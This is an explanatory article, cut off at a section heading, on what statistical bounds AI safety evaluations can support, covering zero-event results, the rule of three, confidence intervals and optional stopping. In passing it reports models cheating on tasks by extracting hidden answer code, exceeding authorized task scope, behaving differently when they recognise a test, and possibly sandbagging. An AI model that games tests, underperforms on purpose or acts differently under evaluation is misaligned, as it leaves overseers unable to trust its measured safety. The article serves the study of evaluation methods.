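# What AI evaluation evidence supports: statistical frameworks, confidence bounds and their assumptions

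## What does an AI evaluation result say?

An AI evaluation is a test that runs an AI system on a limited set of tasks or questions and records what it does. Many evaluations measure ability, such as the share of exam questions a language model answers correctly. Safety evaluations look for unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon, producing a working cyberattack or, in the case of an agent, going beyond the limits of its task. Developers publish the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model, and use them in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint, states that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and that regulators have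 begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight.

A test covers a few hundred or a few thousand runs, but people worry about what the system will do later, when the public uses it far more often and in situations nobody tested. Predicting that behavior from the test runs requires a statistical argument, and its assumptions may not hold. The field has not settled how to make that argument. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in 2026, describes consistent practice for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

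### One observation, three claims

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 520 prompts that ask for something harmful and collects one answer to each. A human or machine judge finds none of the answers harmful. The number 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts, and Kaur uses it for similar calculations. A *trial* is one run of the system, scored once, which here means one prompt and its answer. The *event* is the behaviour the evaluation counts, here a harmful answer. The *event rate* is the probability that a trial produces the event, under a stated way of choosing and scoring trials. If no trial produces the event, the evaluation has a *zero-event result*.

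Developers also report zero-event results for real models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A table in the same announcement lists 0.00% for Astra on an internal benchmark of circumvention. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials alongside either of Astra's results. Zero out of 50 and zero out of 5,000 are both 0.00%, but zero out of 5,000 is much stronger evidence that the behavior is rare.

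Strictly, the 520 answers establish that this chatbot, on this occasion, produced nothing the judge marked as harmful. People usually go on to one of three further claims:

- The chatbot rarely gives harmful answers to prompts like these.
- The chatbot rarely gives harmful answers in use.
- The chatbot is safe.

The claim about prompts like these is an ordinary statistical generalization from a sample to the pool it came from. It requires what Kaur calls statistical sufficiency, a sample large enough to separate signal from noise. For the claim about use, Kaur also asks for a match between the *test distribution*, the mix of situations evaluators choose to draw prompts from, and the *deployment distribution*, the mix the system encounters in public use. Kaur further asks for evidence that the system passed because it avoids harm in general, and not merely because it learned to recognise the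 phrasing of test prompts.

Saying that a system is safe is a larger claim still. It covers events that nobody scored, such as dangerous medical advice or a leaked password, and it includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a count of answers can't provide. For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a preprint on systems already in use such as automated vehicles, proposes that evaluators ask what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, instead of asking what score the system achieved.

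### The parts of a claim

A claim precise enough to test names six things: the system version, the test distribution, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the event and the threshold. *Elicitation* is the effort made to bring out a behaviour, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. For the running example, with a threshold of 1% chosen for illustration, the claim might read:

> Version 1.0 of the chatbot gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1% of trials when the prompts come from the pool that supplied these 520, each prompt gets one plain attempt, and this judge scores the answers.

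In symbols, the claim is $p(S, Q, E, R, H) < p_0$, where $p$ is the event rate, $S$ the system version, $Q$ the test distribution, $E$ the elicitation, $R$ the scoring rule, $H$ the event and $p_0$ the threshold. The rate depends on all five arguments. Kaur observes that changing the elicitation, scoring rule, sampling or threat model (the account of who would misuse the system, and how) changes the number even if the model stays the same.

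For example, suppose the chatbot's true rate is 0.2% per attempt, so the claim above holds. A second evaluator sends every prompt ten times and counts a prompt as an event if any of the ten answers is harmful. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are harmless is $0.998^{10} \approx 0.980$, so the event rate is now about 2% and the claim fails, even though the model hasn't changed. Which evaluator chose better depends on the threat, because most users ask once but a determined attacker keeps asking until the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

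Published results shift in the same way, sometimes by more. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for computer-use safety, where a lower score is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, a ninefold difference. OpenAI's announcement also gives scores of 4.3% and 1.8% for the same models with Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's action. The newer model's advantage shrinks to a factor of 2.4 because the benchmark is now testing each model together with the safeguard.

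Scoring made an even larger difference when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

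Evaluators also need to define the event and the trial together. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 runs of AI agents and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The number of events is therefore 19 if each action counts as one, or 10 if each run with such an action does. Kaur found a harder case in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of responses that were more harmful than the refusal. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which would be closer to what users experience because they receive individual responses.

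*R-BED* (2026), a preprint that sets out a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, requires evaluators to set the threshold before the test, based on how much risk they will tolerate. Otherwise they could look at the data first and pick a threshold that the data clear. Lower thresholds require many more trials. At 95% confidence, 29 trials without an event support a claim that the rate is below 10%, while a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 2,995. Even then, *R-BED* counts the claim as supported only for the stated population, versions, time window and conditions. If the result does not clear the threshold, the claim is "unresolved", and *R-BED* warns against reading that as safe.

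### These questions, or questions like these

An evaluator with 520 prompts might want to know how a system performs on those 520, or on the much larger pool of prompts that resemble them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all potential items similar to those included *generalized accuracy*. The same average can estimate both, but with different uncertainty.

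Two models can both score 50% on a benchmark of 100 questions but differ in how consistently they answer. If the first model always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5 percentage points, and running the same questions again does not reduce it. If the second model has an even chance of answering each question correctly on every run, running each question 25 times reduces the standard error from 5 points to 1. An evaluator who ran each question only once could not tell the two models apart.

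NIST's statisticians applied the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also gives an example of how results vary both between repeated attempts at the same question and from one question to the next. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more between questions. The report's preferred method is a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy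 but requires further assumptions about the data.

If the chatbot's answers never varied, there would be no uncertainty about the 520 prompts. All the uncertainty would concern prompts outside the set, which are the ones people care about. The data do not determine which of those prompts count as similar to the 520. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), another single-author preprint, connects this problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", an invented predicate that applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to things first examined afterwards if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the observations equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

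A benchmark result can likewise fit two competing claims. "The chatbot refuses harmful requests" and "the chatbot refuses harmful requests worded the way this benchmark words them" predict the same results on all 520 prompts, but different results when someone puts a request in the past tense or inside a story. Testing a thousand more prompts written the same way would not distinguish between them. Reynolds concludes that a result supports one limited inference at a time, from particular observations to specified cases under specified conditions, and that evidence for each step in a chain of such inferences does not automatically support the whole chain.

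Sometimes the data contain none of the relevant cases. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a preprint on evaluation protocols, says to check first whether the requested measurement is defined for the case in question. If none of the 520 prompts is in Swahili, a claim about Swahili prompts rests entirely on the assumption that language makes no difference.

### "Can" and "cannot"

One valid success proves that a system can do something, however small the sample or odd the prompt. No set of failures proves that it cannot, because that claim covers every possible attempt. Failures can only put an upper bound on the success rate under the elicitation methods tried.

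In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask whether $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials justify concluding that the success rate is below a safety threshold $p_0$, which is a weaker claim than that the capability is absent. They applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities lacked statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

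A success must also be valid to count as evidence of the ability being tested. When GPT-5.6 Sol copied the expected answer from hidden source code, it showed that it could find the code, but did not show that it could do the task.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest claim about this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a system's best performance. With better tools, more training or a new way of prompting, a system may succeed at a task it previously failed. Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflow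 vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime later ran the same model with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Newer models show the same effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in a plain harness common to all providers and 98.6% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the low effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier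 model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, so the leaderboard results were not proof of what these models cannot do.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. If the danger is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous behaviour, and they may have advantages, such as a copy of the model without safety training. The exception no longer holds if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers then have the same means. Barnett and Thiergart see no such exception for systems that act on their own. Such a system might use abilities its evaluators failed to discover, or deliberately underperform in the test, known as sandbagging.

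Their argument refutes any guarantee that covers every possible elicitation, but not the more modest claim that the event rate is below a threshold with this elicitation and on this test distribution. The dispute over a given safety claim is then about how close the evaluators' efforts came to what a real attacker, or the system itself, would achieve, and counting failures does not settle that question.

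In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case. These include assumptions about the threats considered, the use of test tasks as stand-ins for real ones, and the quality of elicitation. They also include forecasts, such as that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does. Kaur proposes a similar disclosure through a form with 22 fields, including the trial unit, the exact number of events, the number of answers per prompt and the threshold. Laboratories already have the information for most of these fields. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful events and an exact number of trials.

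### The statistical terms

A small test is enough to introduce the statistics: 29 trials, no events, and a threshold of 10%. The *binomial model* gives the probability of each possible count. If every trial has event rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ events in $n$ trials is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The first factor counts the ways to place $k$ events among $n$ trials. When no events occur, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$. A system with an event rate of 10% completes one trial without an event with probability 0.9, and 29 trials with probability $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%.

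Multiplying the 0.9s together relies on *independence*, which means that once the event rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no information about another. Suppose instead that the 29 prompts are rewordings of one request, and that the system either refuses all of them or complies with all of them. The evaluator has then in effect run a single trial, so the chance of seeing no events is 90%.

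Using the same 0.9 each time assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the event rate stays the same from trial to trial and from the test period to the period of use. This assumption can fail if the software is updated, or if the system recognises a test and behaves differently during it. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that such evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show about behaviour outside the tests.

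A *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test tries to reject. For a safety claim, the cautious null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, here that its event rate is 10% or more. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis and clears the system only if all 29 trials pass without an event. The evaluator may wrongly clear a system whose rate is 10%, which happens in 4.7% of tests of such a system, or may fail to clear a good one. A system with a rate of 1% passes with probability $0.99^{29}$, about 75%, so about a quarter of such systems fail. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, so this test has a power of about 75% against a true rate of 1%.

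Many studies start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model makes no difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a preprint on how much AI systems help people do harm, warns that missing a dangerous effect is then the worse error, and calls for at least 95% statistical power. A small study can easily find no significant difference when a serious one exists. For claims of safety, the paper recommends testing directly whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

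An *upper confidence bound* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. It is the event rate at which a result this good would have a probability of exactly 5%. After 29 trials without an event, the bound is the solution of $(1-p)^{29} = 0.05$, which is 9.8%. For the chatbot with 520 harmless answers, the bound is about 0.57%.

A *likelihood ratio* compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. The clean test has a probability of 74.7% if the rate is 1% and 4.7% if it is 10%, so the ratio is about 16 in favour of the lower rate. The probability of the lower rate after taking the result into account, called the *posterior*, also depends on its probability before the test, called the *prior*.

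### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

If an evaluation reports a 95% upper bound of 9.8%, the 95% describes the procedure used to calculate the bound. Over many repetitions, if its assumptions hold, the procedure gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not follow that there is a 95% probability that the true rate in this evaluation is below 9.8%.

Suppose an evaluator gives the 29-trial test to 1,000 systems, of which 900 have an event rate of 10% and 100 have a rate of 1%. About 42 of the 900 poor systems and 75 of the 100 good ones pass without an event, and all 117 receive the same upper bound of 9.8%. That bound is too low for the 42 poor systems, so it is wrong for 36% of the systems that passed. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because 42 wrong bounds in 1,000 tests is fewer than 5%. But all the errors are among the systems that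 passed, which are the ones a developer would release.

If half of the 1,000 systems were good, about 6% of the clean results would come from poor systems. If only 10 were good, the figure would be 86%. Both percentages depend on knowing how many of the systems were good. For a new AI model there is no such population to count, so the prior has to come from judgement or from experience with earlier models, and two careful people may choose different priors.

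## What can be concluded when testing finds no failures?

An evaluator can calculate an upper confidence bound without a prior, using only the number of trials and the number of events, as long as the trials are independent and the event rate doesn't change. When there are no events, the calculation takes one line, and doctors have used it since the 1980s to judge the risk of operations and drugs that have not yet harmed anyone.

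### The rule of three

As in the 29-trial test, a system with event rate $p$ passes $n$ trials without an event with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a chatbot given 520 harmful prompts, the probability of a clean record is 59% if its event rate is 0.1%, 7.4% if the rate is 0.5%, and only 0.5% if the rate is 1%. Setting the probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, $p_U$:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

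For 520 trials the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. The result doesn't exclude any rate below the bound. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, the chatbot would give about 5,000 harmful answers per million prompts of this kind.

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 0.58% for 520 trials. The result is always slightly higher than the exact bound; for 10 trials, it is 30% rather than 26%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their endoscopic operations.

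*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits the rule of three to a 1981 paper by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It also reworks an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make tissues show up on a scan, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the new agent's risk is no more than 1.8%, but that is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. To show with the same confidence that the new agent is safer, doctors would need 1,996 patients without a reaction.

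The 3 in the formula is for a one-sided 95% bound. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and the bound for the chatbot rises to 0.88%. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the 3 becomes 3.7 and the upper limit is 0.71%. Kaur uses the one-sided bound and also calculates 0.57% for 520 prompts.

Winkler and colleagues warn against treating the bound as a cautious estimate and using it in further calculations. Casey, the newborn daughter of Winkler's co-author Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three put the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the probability that Casey had it is under 2%. The researchers'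 own estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. Using the bound therefore made the disorder seem less likely than it was. The same could happen with an AI monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If its operators assume the highest false-alarm rate the data allow, they will take the first real alarm less seriously than they should.

### The bound is also a test

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the chatbot's event rate is below 1%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is 1% or more. If the rate is exactly 1%, the probability of seeing no events in 520 trials is 0.5%, and at higher rates it is even lower. This is below the 5% significance level, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the rate is below 1%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the probability is 7.4%, so the evaluator can't conclude that the rate is below the threshold.

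If the evaluator repeats the test for every possible threshold, the test rejects every threshold above 0.57% and none below. The upper bound is therefore the lowest threshold that the 520 trials can rule out. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same correspondence between tests and intervals in general. They point out that both rely on the same assumptions, so an evaluator who distrusts an interval gains nothing by reporting a significance test instead.

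The choice of null hypothesis determines whether a system passes when there is too little data. If the null hypothesis is "the failure rate is at least 1%", an evaluator needs at least 299 trials to reject it at the 5% level, because with fewer, even zero failures isn't enough. If the null hypothesis is instead "the failure rate is at most 1%", the system counts as safe until the data show otherwise. In a test of 50 trials, rejecting this hypothesis at the same level takes three failures. A system with a true failure rate of 3% produces fewer than three in 81% of such tests, and so passes. This gives developers an incentive to test less, since a system tested with no trials would always pass.

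Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for absent capabilities, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the cautious null hypothesis. After $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one observed, assuming a success rate exactly at the threshold $p_0$, and checks that the total is no more than the permitted error $\alpha$, usually 5%:

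$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^i (1-p_0)^{n-i} \le \alpha.$$

With no successes, only the first term remains, which is again $(1-p_0)^n$. An evaluator can still reach a favourable conclusion after a few successes, but needs more trials to do so. For a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 trials if none succeeds, 473 if one does and 628 if two do.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give a test's power at each possible true rate. The models in the reports they found underpowered may well lack the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to show it. For instance, 50 failed attempts exclude only success rates above 5.8%. If the policy concern is an attack that works one time in a hundred, a 50-attempt test can't show that the success rate is lower than that, even if every attempt fails.

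### When some trials produce the event

The standard exact method for any number of events is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which its inventors published in 1934. For $k$ events in $n$ trials, the two ends of a 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, are the solutions of

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of events in $n$ independent trials. At the lower end, a count as high as the observed one would be a 1-in-40 surprise, and at the upper end a count as low would be. When $k = 0$ the lower end is zero. The one-sided version puts the whole 5% at the upper end, and with no events it is the formula behind the rule of three. If one of the chatbot's 520 answers had been harmful, the one-sided upper bound would have risen from 0.57% to 0.91%.

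A small number of attempts leaves a wide confidence interval. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, gives results for "The Last Ones", a cyber range the institute built to simulate a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. These intervals are too wide to conclude that Mythos Preview is twice as likely to complete the attack.

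Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so the comparison needs its own test. Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine successes in twenty attempts as given and calculates how often they would split at least as unevenly as six to three, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. The result is 37%, so the data don't establish a difference. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need a little over 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

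Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally plausible for each model, these counts give a probability of about 90% that Mythos Preview has the higher rate, which leaves about a 10% chance that GPT-5.5 is as good or better.

Mythos Preview completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Ten failures in ten attempts would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. All these rates also depend on AISI's set-up. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. AISI also expects performance to keep improving beyond the largest budget it allowed, 100 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text).

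### Five answers from the same 520 trials

Many AI evaluations report a simpler interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT). According to this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the observed event rate is $\hat p$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With no events, $\hat p$ is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Taken literally, this would prove that the chatbot never gives a harmful answer, whether the test included 520 harmless answers or only five. Medical researchers knew about this problem long before language models. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximations cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events, and that researchers often leave the interval out.

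Bowyer and colleagues measured how badly the normal approximation performs on small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, choosing the true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, and checked how often the 95% interval contained it. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall from 95% looks small because most of the simulated accuracies were well away from 0 and 100%.

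The method does much worse when events are rare. If the chatbot's true rate is 0.1%, 59% of evaluations with 520 prompts will produce no harmful answer, and the resulting zero-width interval will miss the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 41% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues' warning concerns benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, but for safety evaluations the expected number of events is a better guide than the number of trials. Here, 520 trials produce about half an event on average.

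In place of the normal approximation, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which uses the variance expected at each candidate rate instead of the sample variance. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval unnecessarily wide, but the extra width may be worth accepting for safety claims. For the 520 clean trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.52%, slightly lower than the exact Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.57%. If the true rate is just above 0.52%, the chatbot still has a 6.7% chance of a clean record, in which case the Wilson bound is too low. The Clopper–Pearson method keeps the chance of such an error to 5% or less whatever the true rate is, while the Wilson method comes close to 5% on average.

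Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, is more cautious by a wide margin. For independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_U = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

which for 520 clean trials is 5.4%.

| Method | 95% upper bound from 0 events in 520 trials |
|---|---|
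| Normal approximation | 0% |
| Wilson score | 0.52% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.57% |
| Rule of three | 0.58% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 5.4% |

Hoeffding's bound is valid, but it is more than nine times the exact one. The inequality has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when an event happens half the time and is far greater than the variance of a rare event. The ratio between the two bounds also grows with the sample size, because the exact bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and Hoeffding's only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure under the exact method and about 1.5 million under Hoeffding's inequality.

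### A certificate that needs too many trials

The preprint *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing AI regulation on Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of disturbances the system must handle. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

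Much of this is sound. The developer can't move the threshold after seeing the data, and the decision rule has the cautious null hypothesis built in, so a small test can't certify anything. The difficulty is the sample size. As their example, Levy and Perl take the vision system of an automatic emergency brake and borrow aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, $\delta = 10^{-9}$ per hour of operation. They say that for 99% confidence the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out the required number of samples in advance, but they don't work it out. Even if the test finds no failures at all, it is

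$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

With Hoeffding's bound, a computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The exact method needs 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which the same computer would finish in 77 minutes, but nobody has that many independent images of pedestrians. Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to abandon systems that are in fact safe. At this threshold, every developer who relied on the bounds would have to abandon even a safe system.

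The exact method needs a count of failures, which the tools RoMA and gRoMA don't produce. For each image, RoMA generates random disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to estimate the probability of a misclassification. gRoMA averages these probabilities over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the choice of images, but this doesn't cover errors in the fitted probabilities. In one test on language models given text with typing errors, RoMA's estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the rates found by exact counting. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the failure rate that the certificate is supposed to exclude.

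A regulator would also need to convert units, since the threshold is a rate per hour and the test measures a rate per disturbed image. The braking example contains no measurements from a real system, and Levy and Perl leave full empirical validation to future work. Their rule for granting certificates could still work without Hoeffding's inequality if developers scored each disturbed image as a pass or a failure and used the exact bound. They would then have to accept thresholds loose enough to test with a feasible number of trials.

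### How many trials, and which systems pass

A system with a failure rate of 0.1%, the limit, passes the 2,995-trial test just under 5% of the time, as intended, but many systems with rates below the limit also fail. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes with probability $0.9995^{2995}$, or about 22%. At 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the probability is 74%. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a rate near 0.0075%, about a thirteenth of the limit.

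A developer who expects a rate close to the limit can run a longer test that permits some events. With about 19,500 trials and at most 12 events allowed, a system at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time, while one at half the limit passes about 81% of the time. Raising the power from 22% to 81% takes more than six times as many trials.

Kaur has calculated how often systems with various true rates would get through tests of various sizes without a single event. A recalculation confirms the figures:

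| True event rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first three sizes in the table are those of existing test sets. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the Chinese subset of SafetyBench has 2,100 questions. The table shows what tests of these sizes would allow us to conclude if they counted harmful answers. It doesn't describe the quality of the existing tests, since XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

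Kaur calls these figures false-certification probabilities. The name is accurate if the rate in question is unacceptable and people treat any test record without failures as proof of safety. An evaluator who applies the one-sided test would never conclude from 520 trials that a rate is below 0.1%, so the name doesn't apply in that case.

If a system gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a test of 520 prompts is enough to keep the risk of false certification below 5%, and Kaur finds that seven of eight widely used test sets are large enough to do this. If the system gives a harmful answer only once in 100,000, it is nearly certain to show no failures in a test of 250 or even 5,000 trials. It would also pass a 10,000-trial test nine times out of ten, and then produce about ten harmful answers in every million.

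Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more trials. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the event rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. A developer could therefore have enough data to show that a new model's event rate is below 1%, but far too little to show that the model is safer than the old one.

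## Does it matter when testing stops and how many things are tested?

A run of 299 trials without a failure rules out a failure rate of 1% only if the evaluator decides in advance to run the test once. Suppose a tester instead starts counting again after every failure and stops at the first run of 299 trials without one. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes each attempt with probability $0.99^{299}$, about 5%. The tester is certain to get a passing run eventually, and on average needs 20 attempts and about 1,900 trials. If the report mentions only the last 299 trials, they will appear to rule out a rate of 1% for a system that has exactly that rate. A system with a failure rate of 2% would also pass eventually, after about 21,000 trials on average.

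A developer who patches the system after each failure has a better reason to restart the test, because the new version may be safer. But if the patches have no effect, the chance of eventually passing by luck is the same as it would be without them.

Extending a test that has gone badly causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose an evaluator plans to clear a system if it has no failures in 299 trials, using a failure-rate threshold of 1%. If the system fails that test, the evaluator extends it to 473 trials and allows one failure, and if there are still too many, extends it to 628 and allows two. Each test alone has an error rate of at most 5%, but an evaluator who follows this plan will clear a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% in 9.3% of cases. With no limit on the extensions, the error keeps growing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems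 with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continuously checks an ordinary significance test will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about it to research on extrasensory perception in the 1940s. It also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A researcher who was lead author on a well-known study of "power posing", and later disavowed its conclusion, recalled that checking along the way had "seemed like saving money". That is a reasonable motive, and some tests allow researchers to check results as they collect data.

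### Wald's sequential test

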